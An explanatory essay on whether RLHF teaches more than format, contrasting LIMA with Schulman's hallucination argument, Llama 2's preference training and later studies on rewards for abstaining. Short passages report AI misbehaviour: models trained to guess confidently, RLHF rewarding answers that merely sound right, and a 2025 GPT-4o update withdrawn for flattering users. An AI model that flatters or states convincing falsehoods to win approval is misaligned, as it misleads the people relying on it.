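# How RLHF Practitioners Answered LIMA: Schulman, Llama 2 and Lambert on What Preference Training Adds

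## LIMA and the claim that alignment teaches only format

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and by early 2023 several of the leading chatbots had been trained with some version of it. The method is expensive because people must compare many thousands of answers. In May 2023, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from a team based mostly at Meta, questioned how much RLHF adds. The team trained a chatbot on 1,000 examples of good answers, without human feedback, and people sometimes preferred it to better-known competitors. They concluded that a language model learns almost everything it knows before it is trained to talk to users, and that the later training mostly teaches it a format.

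Several people who train models with human feedback have argued that this training teaches more than format. They include John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on ChatGPT; the Meta team that built the Llama 2 models; and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models and writes about how others do it. Their arguments depend on what each stage of training gives a model to learn from.

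### How a chat model was made in 2023

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, including Schulman, set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes ChatGPT's training in the same steps. One of the OpenAI team's sample prompts, "Write a story about a wise frog", can illustrate each step.

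In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes fables, children's books, articles about amphibians, and school worksheets on which "write a story about a wise frog" is one exercise in a list. The result is a base model, which continues text. Even if it has learned a good deal about how fables go, it may respond to the prompt with another exercise, because that is also a likely continuation.

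Post-training is everything that happens after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If a prompt asks for a story about a frog, a person writes a good one and the model is trained to reproduce it token by token. For a prompt x and a written answer y, training minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), so the loss is higher wherever the model gave a low probability to the token the writer chose. OpenAI's contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Each demonstration shows the model one answer, but not whether a different answer would have been better or worse.

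Preference data fill that gap. The fine-tuned model writes several frog stories and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs in which one answer beats another. They trained a reward model on such pairs, covering 33,000 prompts, to give any answer a score r. The loss for one pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where x is the prompt, y_w is the winning answer, y_l is the losing one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Two stories with equal scores have even odds, while a story that leads by two points should win about 88% of the time.

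In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes a fresh frog story, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring stories become more likely. A model pushed hard enough in this way will find strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The OpenAI team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, and maximised

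r(x, y) − β log [π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)],

where the two π terms are the probabilities that the current model and the fine-tuned model assign to the story, and β sets the weight of the penalty. (Their final version also mixed in some ordinary pretraining.) The model now learns from its own attempts, bad ones included, where in SFT it learned only from someone else's good ones. Schulman's argument that imitation teaches models to make things up starts from this difference.

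### What LIMA did

Zhou and colleagues started from LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, and stopped after SFT. Their training data consisted of 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 50 items from an existing collection of language tasks, and 200 prompts and answers they wrote themselves. They wanted the prompts to vary widely and the answers to share one style, that of a helpful assistant. To keep that style, they threw out Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, used the first person or referred to other answers.

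The test set had 300 prompts, 230 written by the authors and 70 from Reddit. For each prompt, a crowd worker saw one answer from LIMA and one from a rival, and chose the better one or marked neither as significantly better. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with the crowd workers nearly as often as they agreed with each other (78% against 82%, with half credit when only one of the two judges called a tie). The rivals were Alpaca 65B, the same LLaMA model after SFT on 52,000 examples; DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through RLHF; Google's Bard; Anthropic's Claude; and GPT-4.

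| LIMA against | Human judges: win / tie / loss (%) | GPT-4 as judge: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | 64 / 19 / 17 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 / 21 / 35 | 54 / 23 / 23 |
| Bard | 33 / 25 / 42 | 27 / 26 / 47 |
| Claude | 24 / 22 / 54 | 14 / 23 / 63 |
| GPT-4 | 18 / 25 / 57 | 19 / 15 / 66 |

The paper's best-known figures come from its abstract, which counts wins and ties together. LIMA's answer was at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. The table shows that human judges preferred GPT-4 about three times as often as they preferred LIMA, which does not support the technology site The Decoder's headline, *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level*.

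The authors also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, without comparing them to another model's. They rated 50% excellent and another 38% acceptable, so 88% met the prompt's requirements.

LIMA examines why so few examples worked so well through smaller experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave an average score of 3.83, compared with 3.33 for the same number of unfiltered answers, so quality mattered. Training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which were well written but all answered "how to" questions, gave 3.49. LIMA attributes this lower score to the lack of variety, but acknowledges that the two sites differ in other ways. Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not improve the score.

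That plateau is the most striking of the three results, but it has two limitations. ChatGPT's instructions reserved the top grade for answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so the scale itself partly measured format. The experiment also tested only more demonstrations of the same sort, so it doesn't show what spending the same money on comparisons between answers would have achieved.

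### The hypothesis and its corollary

Zhou and colleagues propose that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while alignment (their word for the later training) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. The web contains text from trolls, textbooks and patient experts, and on this view post-training only has to teach the model to write like the patient experts. Zhou and colleagues infer that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

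The hypothesis concerns where a model's knowledge comes from, and the corollary concerns how much data post-training needs. The corollary follows from the hypothesis only if teaching a model to pick out a format takes little data, which may not be true. Every fact a model can state could come from pretraining, and it could still take a million human judgments to make the model use those facts dependably. Equally, 1,000 examples might produce a pleasing chatbot even if further training would have taught it something new. So a good result with 1,000 examples does not establish the hypothesis, and a company's need for a great deal of preference data does not refute it. The corollary is also imprecise, because LIMA does not define what counts as tuning a model "sufficiently".

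LIMA's main experiment tests the corollary, and the better evidence for the hypothesis comes from the paper's smaller results. LIMA's training set contained no multi-turn conversations, yet the model could hold one, if not well: it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After retraining with 30 added sample dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46. In another trial, six examples with prescribed layouts were enough for the model to produce a structured marketing plan, although none of the six was a marketing plan. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from nothing, so it must already have had most of the ability. But holding a conversation and following a layout are close to what LIMA calls format, so we can learn little from these trials about whether other kinds of post-training, on other tasks, could add a capability.

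The corollary has lasted longer in teaching than the claim it came from. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses LIMA to teach students that a few good examples work better than a large number of poor ones.

### The missing comparison

Zhou and colleagues say their results show the power of pretraining relative to large-scale instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, but they never applied RLHF to their own model. They could have measured what preference training adds by collecting preferences over LIMA's answers, training a reward model, running PPO, and comparing LIMA before and after. Instead, they compared LIMA with other companies' products, which differed from it in base model, size and data. LIMA's win over DaVinci003 may mean that RLHF adds little, or that LLaMA 65B was the better base model. One could as easily argue the opposite from Claude, which beat LIMA 54 to 24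 after reinforcement learning from AI feedback, though the paper lists it at 52 billion parameters, fewer than LIMA has. Neither inference is safe when the models differ in so many ways. Only Alpaca had the same base model as LIMA, and that comparison was between two kinds of SFT.

Doubts about reinforcement learning were already circulating that spring. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) recounts that OpenAI had recently disclosed that DaVinci003 was the only model in its series trained with PPO, although its predecessor already worked very well without it. The study, published in the same month as LIMA, made the comparison that LIMA lacks by taking a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA through each stage of training and having people compare its answers with DaVinci003's. The base model won 7% of the time. SFT on 10,000 examples raised that to 44%, and 52,000 examples brought no further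 gain (41%). PPO on human preferences, starting from the 10,000-example model, raised the win rate to 55%.

SFT produced most of the improvement and extra demonstrations produced none, much as LIMA would lead one to expect. Preference training then added eleven points, but Dubois and colleagues could not tell how much of that gain was style, because answers more than doubled in length after PPO and their judges liked longer answers. Preference training also helped in an earlier comparison on a much larger model. InstructGPT beat a version of GPT-3 with SFT alone about 73% of the time, and people who had supplied none of the training data ranked the models similarly. I think these results are fairly good evidence that post-training can satisfy users' preferences better than 1,000 demonstrations alone can, but they neither support nor weaken the hypothesis about knowledge.

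### An early critique

An early online critic called the paper misleading and objected first to its treatment of ties. "Neither is significantly better" is a weaker verdict than "equally good", and adding such cases to LIMA's wins overstates its performance. The critic therefore estimated how judges would have voted if forced to choose, assuming that preferences follow a bell curve and that judges call a tie when their preference is weak. LIMA would then win 29% of the time against GPT-4, 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca. Discarding the ties instead would lower its win rate against GPT-4 to 24%.

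The recalculation makes the headline result less impressive but leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. Zhou and colleagues had published the full breakdown, and GPT-4 was the best model available at the time, so losing to it is not a poor result for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples.

The critic's other main objection was that RLHF aims at safety and consistency, and that a preference test misses both. A chatbot could win the comparison by giving slightly better answers than its rival, yet be worse overall because it abuses the user one time in ten. The objection overstates RLHF's historical focus on safety and consistency. Ouyang and colleagues name labelers' preference ratings as their main metric, and during training they put helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm. But the point about consistency holds, because LIMA gave only one answer to each of 300 prompts,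 and a test that small can easily miss a rare failure.

LIMA's own safety results support the critic. The training set included 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. When asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to make it sleep, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. The rival models answered the same prompts, which were part of the main test set, but the paper reports safety grades only for LIMA, so the 80% can't be compared with their results. The paper does acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer.

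The critic also complained that the paper reports no standard benchmarks. The omission matters less for exams of general knowledge, because the hypothesis predicts that post-training will barely change those scores. It matters more for truthfulness. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, already existed, and InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on it about twice as often as GPT-3. LIMA could have included this test but did not, so it has no measurement of the fault that most concerned Schulman.

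Later work gave LIMA some support. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports strong performance from base models with no fine-tuning, using only examples placed in the prompt. If a prompt can bring out an assistant's behaviour, much of that behaviour must already be available in the base model. The critic's doubts still apply to how reliably a prompt or a small training set brings it out.

### The order of events

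Schulman made his argument before LIMA was published, in a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April 2023. The EECS department's event page, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advertised the lecture as covering the work behind ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues posted LIMA on 18 May, and it later appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2023. In July, Meta released Llama 2, the successor to the model on which LIMA was built. The Llama 2 report cites LIMA with approval, but describes preference training on a scale that LIMA had suggested might be unnecessary.

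## John Schulman's argument that imitation teaches models to make things up

Schulman had inside knowledge of RLHF and a stake in it. He was the lead author of the 2017 paper on PPO, and Manke, writing for UC Berkeley, reports that Schulman led the OpenAI team that developed ChatGPT. In his Berkeley lecture, he asked why chatbots like it hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. He partly blamed supervised fine-tuning, which he called behavior cloning.

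### Facts the model has and facts it lacks

In The Decoder's account of the lecture, Schulman said a pretrained model stores facts in something like a graph. Fine-tuning teaches the model a function that turns these stored facts into answers. For example, the training data might pair the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already stores that fact, it learns to look it up and give it as the answer, rather than learning anything new about films.

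Now suppose the data also include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the store does not contain the answer, "Solo". The written answer is correct, but the model cannot look it up, so it can learn from the example to produce a plausible title anyway. When later asked about another film missing from the store, it will again produce a plausible title, which will probably be false.

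Imitation can also cause the opposite error. If a demonstration gives "I don't know" as the answer to a question whose answer the model has stored, the model learns to withhold information it could have given the user.

Contractors can't prevent either error by writing carefully, because they can check whether an answer is true but usually can't tell whether a particular model's stored knowledge includes it. Schulman expected the same problem when another model writes the answers, as in the Alpaca recipe. He predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's outputs would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more, because it has less stored knowledge than ChatGPT.

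*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), published the following month, supports half of that prediction. It reports that copying a stronger model's outputs improved open models' style and instruction following, but the models still fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these shortfalls. A shortfall in factuality is weaker than what Schulman predicted, though, since a model can lack knowledge without becoming more likely to make things up.

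### How to hedge and when to hedge

Schulman thought models have some usable signal of whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions, and his remedy depends on it. The demonstrations should therefore include answers that express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. Imitating these answers teaches the model how to hedge but not when, because that depends on what the model knows. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so guesses about facts it lacks tend to score badly, and the model can learn the limits of its knowledge. He also wanted models to look things up and cite sources, a topic that took up about 13 minutes of the hour, judging by the chapter list of UC Berkeley EECS's recording.

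Schulman's argument is compatible with LIMA's hypothesis that knowledge comes from pretraining, and relies on a very similar idea. It conflicts with the corollary that a small set of good examples is enough, because even flawless examples contain no information about which facts a given model has learned.

Some arithmetic shows what the score has to do. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and loses c points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That beats abstaining when

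p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 3 the threshold is 0.75. If a model has a 90% chance of being right, answering scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average, so it should answer. At 60%, the average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. With c = 0 the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess.

Imitating complete answers sets no such threshold. SFT raises the probability of the written answer regardless of how likely the model was to reach it on its own, and its loss neither penalizes false answers nor rewards abstentions. Someone could build a threshold into the demonstrations by first testing what the model knows and then writing "I don't know" wherever it fails, but ordinary demonstrations, including LIMA's, are not made this way.

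### Goldberg's restatement and the replies to it

Within days of the lecture, Goldberg (2023) set out the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Goldberg, a natural language processing researcher, had been puzzled that anyone would use reinforcement learning when learning from demonstrations is so much easier. One common reason given for using it is that a question has many good answers and imitation rewards only one of them. He found this unconvincing because supervised training works so well in practice.

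He took negative feedback more seriously. Someone who only supplies demonstrations can mislead a learner by leaving out important ones, even if every demonstration is correct. This is much harder to do when the learner can propose its own answers and be corrected.

The argument he took from Schulman applies to only one of three kinds of query, those that ask for a fact from the model's own knowledge. The other two kinds supply a text to summarise or translate, or ask for creative work such as a story. If the model lacks the fact, SFT may make it memorise that question and answer, which does little harm or good. But training is meant to generalise, and here the model learns to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answers. He summarised this as "supervised training teaches the model to lie".

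Goldberg says this argument "provably holds". That is too strong, because he offers no proof and only experiments can show how a network generalises. He is more cautious about the remedy, reinforcement learning. It can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it, so he would first teach the phrase by imitation. He would then score correct answers very high, abstentions fairly low and wrong answers strongly negative, though he warns that this balance is hard to get right.

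Under the essay, one reader objected that a chart in the InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, shows SFT models hallucinating less than models trained with RLHF. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. The paper's text gives hallucination rates of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, but none for SFT alone.

The chart is evidence against the view that RLHF reduces every kind of hallucination, but it has little bearing on Schulman's argument. It covers tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, so it does not matter which facts the model has stored. Goldberg himself thought supervised training was very effective for such tasks.

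The same paper's results on TruthfulQA, which gives the model no source text, are more relevant. In the standard question-and-answer format, the largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time. SFT raised this only to 27%, while PPO raised it to 75% (69% with pretraining text mixed in). SFT also raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but almost all of that gain came from answers that told the user little. This pattern would be expected if imitation teaches a model to hedge without teaching it when to do so. TruthfulQA is an imperfect test of the idea, however, because it asks about popular misconceptions, where a model's error often comes from a falsehood it learned from the web rather than a gap in its knowledge.

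The other objection was that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so training on the Han Solo question should add "Solo" to the model's stored knowledge, as the trainer wants.

### Training on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when fine-tuning introduces new facts. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, factual questions built from Wikidata, a public database. They repeated each question many times, using ten different sets of worked examples, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

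The model learned unknown facts far more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to then, the unknown facts had done almost nothing to lower its accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned all the facts in the data, and its accuracy was clearly lower. When trained only on unknown facts, the model scored 37.5% at its peak and 25.8% at the end. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, its score fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

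A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning an unknown fact thus cost roughly as much accuracy as learning a known one gained. The damage also spread to types of question that were absent from the training data. So the objection is right that the missing fact can enter the store, but by then the model has become worse at using the facts it had before.

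*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two other findings that suggest different reasons for this. In one, models answered unfamiliar questions with the kind of response that their training data had paired with such questions, which is very close to Schulman's account. In the other, newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. If that is the main cause, the errors come from particular new answers appearing where they don't belong, not from a general lesson about guessing.

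Gekhman and colleagues used one model and short factual questions, and the harm appeared only with long training. Fifty passes over the data is a lot, although OpenAI trained its InstructGPT SFT models for 16. Meta has applied the lesson. Gekhman and colleagues note that it took care to align the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 with what the model had learned in pretraining.

The results also support LIMA's view that models acquire facts mainly in pretraining, but the choice of fine-tuning examples affected how well the model used those facts. Training on facts that the base model got right only some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for facts that it always got right, and Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style. However, the results don't favour larger sets of demonstrations, and if unknown facts cause the harm, 1,000 examples may well be safer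 than 52,000.

A further experiment weakens the claim that only reinforcement learning can teach a model when to abstain. In a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, the team replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". At its peak, the original model answered every test question and got 43% right. The retrained model answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, and correct answers from 43% to about 36%.

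This was ordinary SFT, but the labels came from testing that particular model. Information about the model's own answers seems to be essential, and reinforcement learning collects it during training. Goldberg allowed for something like this, since he counted any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning.

### The reward sets the threshold

Imitation cannot be the whole cause of hallucination, because base models hallucinate too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper largely from OpenAI, derive a lower limit for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%.)

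Kalai and colleagues then ask why the problem survives post-training, and their answer amounts to c = 0, meaning no penalty for a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who wants a high score should train a model to guess. They propose that each test question state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is the formula above solved for c. (They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula yields 3.) They also reprint OpenAI's evidence that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which shows that reinforcement learning does not guarantee better judgment about uncertainty.

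In *TruthRL* (2025), later published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wei, Yang and colleagues changed only the method's reward. They trained two small chat models on factual questions. One version of the reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", so it penalized a wrong guess no more than an abstention. The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold for answering at a 0.5 chance of being correct. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents, averaged over four sets of questions. The abstention rates are what is left after subtracting the rates of correct and wrong answers from the total.

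| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chat model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as wrong | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

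As Schulman predicted, SFT on correct answers made the model stop abstaining and give far more wrong answers. Training on bare answers may also have harmed the model's reasoning in general, which could explain some of the damage, because the same kind of training cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83% to 16%. But when the team supplied documents that might contain the answer, SFT raised the wrong-answer rate by 5 points instead of 22. For the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the increase shrank less, from 17 points to 13. We would expect these smaller increases if much of the harm comes from training a model to give answers it has no means of finding.

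The last two rows are the most instructive because both use reinforcement learning and differ only in the score for abstaining. When abstentions were scored as wrong, the model gave the most correct answers in the table, but also more wrong answers than the untrained model. When abstentions were scored as 0, wrong answers fell by two thirds and the model kept most of its correct ones.

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining, this time with documents supplied. Scores of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 imply thresholds for answering of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%. SFT on "I don't know" labels did reasonably well in the table, but it lost far more correct answers than the better reward did.

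In mathematics, too, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions when the reward did not discourage confident answers. Adding unanswerable mathematics problems to the training data made the drop in refusals smaller.

### What raters can judge

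The RLHF row in the table raises doubts about Schulman's remedy, since the model gave slightly more wrong answers after preference training than before. He had acknowledged the difficulty in the lecture, saying that a reward model trained on rankings gives little indication of how much better or more correct the preferred answer is. Raters often lack the information to check a claim, and they may miss one error in a hundred lines of code. RLHF therefore rewards human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", as The Decoder quotes him.

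When people rank answers, nobody chooses the value of c in the threshold. If raters cannot spot a well-written falsehood, it gets nearly as much reward as the truth and more than "I don't know", so the model maximizes its reward by always answering. Eric Mitchell observes in a Stanford dissertation that annotators often prefer the more eloquent answer to the more factual one.

Raters can also push the threshold too high. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

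OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of release because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

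## Llama 2 on a small set of demonstrations and a large set of preferences

Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 on more than a million human comparisons. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) agreed with LIMA that a chatbot needs few demonstrations if they are good. They also argued that demonstrations can improve a model only up to a point, and that people's judgments can improve it further.

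### Why Meta stopped collecting demonstrations

The team began SFT with a public collection of instructions and answers. They found that much of the third-party data lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation, so they set aside millions of these examples and paid contractors to write better ones. They report that results "notably improved" but give no figures. One of the new examples is a rhyming poem with a line for each of the first ten chemical elements.

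Touvron and colleagues call their findings "similar in spirit" to LIMA's under the heading "Quality Is All You Need". They stopped collecting examples at 27,540, far fewer than the millions they set aside but 27 times as many as LIMA used.

The Llama 2 team then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model, and was surprised to find that the model's answers were often competitive. More demonstrations will add little if a model already writes about as well as the people teaching it, so the team moved its annotators to comparing answers. In safety training too, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's after a few thousand demonstrations, and the team switched entirely to RLHF.

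Another observation favours small datasets. The team trained the model on 1,000 demonstrations about dated events, with questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president. In dozens of manual tests, the model could then organise its knowledge by date. This skill goes beyond layout, but the model must have learned most of the dates in pretraining.

### How Meta used 1.4 million comparisons

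For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose one, and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 50 for every demonstration. It collected them in weekly batches because a reward model loses accuracy once the chat model produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two goals can conflict. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, may be helpful but are not safe. Both reward models started from checkpoints of the chat model because, as Touvron and colleagues explain, a reward model with different knowledge from the chat model might favour hallucinations. Starting from these checkpoints removes one source of the problem Schulman described, but it does not remove the falsehoods that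 annotators miss.

The ranking loss is OpenAI's with a margin m, which is larger when the annotator expressed a stronger preference:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m).

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 without a margin and 0.31 with a margin of 1, so adding the margin pushes the two scores further apart during training. The margin helped the helpfulness reward model most on pairs where one answer was clearly better.

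Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5. Until V4 it used only rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the latest model generated several answers to each prompt and Meta fine-tuned the model on the answer the reward model scored highest. After that, Meta applied PPO to the model produced by rejection sampling. As in OpenAI's recipe, PPO maximised the reward minus a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The reward was normally based on the helpfulness score, but the safety score replaced it for risky prompts and for answers that scored below 0.15 on safety. The penalty's weight β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

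Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples for rejection sampling, and the smaller models learned from its best answers. Schulman had warned that small models trained on a larger model's outputs would hallucinate more. On TruthfulQA, at least, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 33% for the base version to 57% for the chat version.

### Why judging may teach more than writing

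Touvron and colleagues recall that many of them at first preferred demonstrations, which provide a denser training signal than comparisons. They explain why they changed their minds in a passage headed "Beyond Human Supervision".

Even skilled annotators vary widely in how they write, and a model trained on their answers learns to reproduce the poor ones too. The skill of the best annotators also limits how well the model can perform. Annotators are arguably more consistent when they compare answers, and they can recognise a better answer than they could write. A reward model trained on their choices gives bad answers low scores, and RLHF then makes those answers less common.

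A hypothetical example shows how selection can raise quality. If the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, the best of ten will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 94% of the model's answers. A real judge makes mistakes, and if its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the answer it scores highest will average half that gain, 0.77 standard deviations, which is still better than about 78% of answers. If fine-tuning raised the model's average to this level without changing the spread, a second round would add another 0.77 standard deviations. In practice the spread would probably shrink.

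The reward model's accuracy suggests how realistic that correlation is. If scores and quality both follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the judge will pick the better of two random answers with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality picks the better of two answers two times in three. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of test pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40 and a gain of 0.62 standard deviations from choosing its favorite of ten samples. Its accuracy was 80.7% where annotators had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% where they saw almost no difference. So even a mediocre judge can improve a model, especially by rejecting its worst answers. But "quality" here means only what annotators prefer, and these calculations don't measure whether they prefer true answers.

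Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested whether training a reward model has any advantage over training a language model directly on the same comparisons. In theory, a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it. The team trained small models to summarise text with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses the comparisons directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to score 25 new summaries per prompt, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. GPT-4o judged the second method's summaries to be better.

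Their explanation is that recognising a good summary is a simpler skill than writing one, so a model can learn it from fewer examples. They found that a reward model much smaller than the writing model chose summaries almost as well as one of the same size. The experiment gives a reason why a separate reward model could be worth training, but it does not show that people judge better than they write.

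### How Llama 2-Chat compared with ChatGPT

Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat ahead of ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that these reward models might favour Llama 2-Chat, which had been trained on their scores, so they also used GPT-4 as a judge. It chose the latest version over ChatGPT more than 60% of the time.

Human raters were less enthusiastic, judging the largest Llama 2-Chat roughly level with ChatGPT. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each, it won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Agreement between raters was modest, at the lower end of a range from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. The test included no coding or reasoning prompts.

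The reward models also failed to detect at least one fault. V3 was trained only on samples from V2, and it got worse at rhyming even as its overall scores rose. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data reportedly solved the problem. The team found the fault by reading the poems and could easily have missed a less obvious one.

### Did RLHF produce the superior writing?

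Touvron and colleagues go further than these results when they "posit" that language models' superior writing is "fundamentally driven by RLHF". They cite two studies as evidence that models surpass human annotators, but neither study tests what made the models better.

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT sort 6,183 tweets and news articles into categories such as topic and political stance. It was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers. The study did not compare them on writing.

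The other study, Huang, Kwak and An's *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (2023), does include a little writing. They asked ChatGPT whether each of 795 tweets from a hate-speech dataset was implicitly hateful and had it explain each answer in one sentence. Raters found its explanations clearer than the human ones (5.39 against 4.68 out of 7) but not significantly more informative. The human texts were notes on what each tweet implied, and the paper's example is only a few words long. Neither study compares ChatGPT with a version that had SFT alone, so neither can attribute its performance to RLHF.

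Meta's observations count against the claim. In the check of 180 examples, the model whose answers were competitive with human-written ones had not yet gone through RLHF. The model whose safe answers were more detailed than the average annotator's had also learned from demonstrations. SFT evidently doesn't limit a model to the quality of its average annotator, perhaps because the model also draws on its pretraining data. Preference training may well have improved the writing further, but Meta did not measure how much each stage contributed to the final quality.

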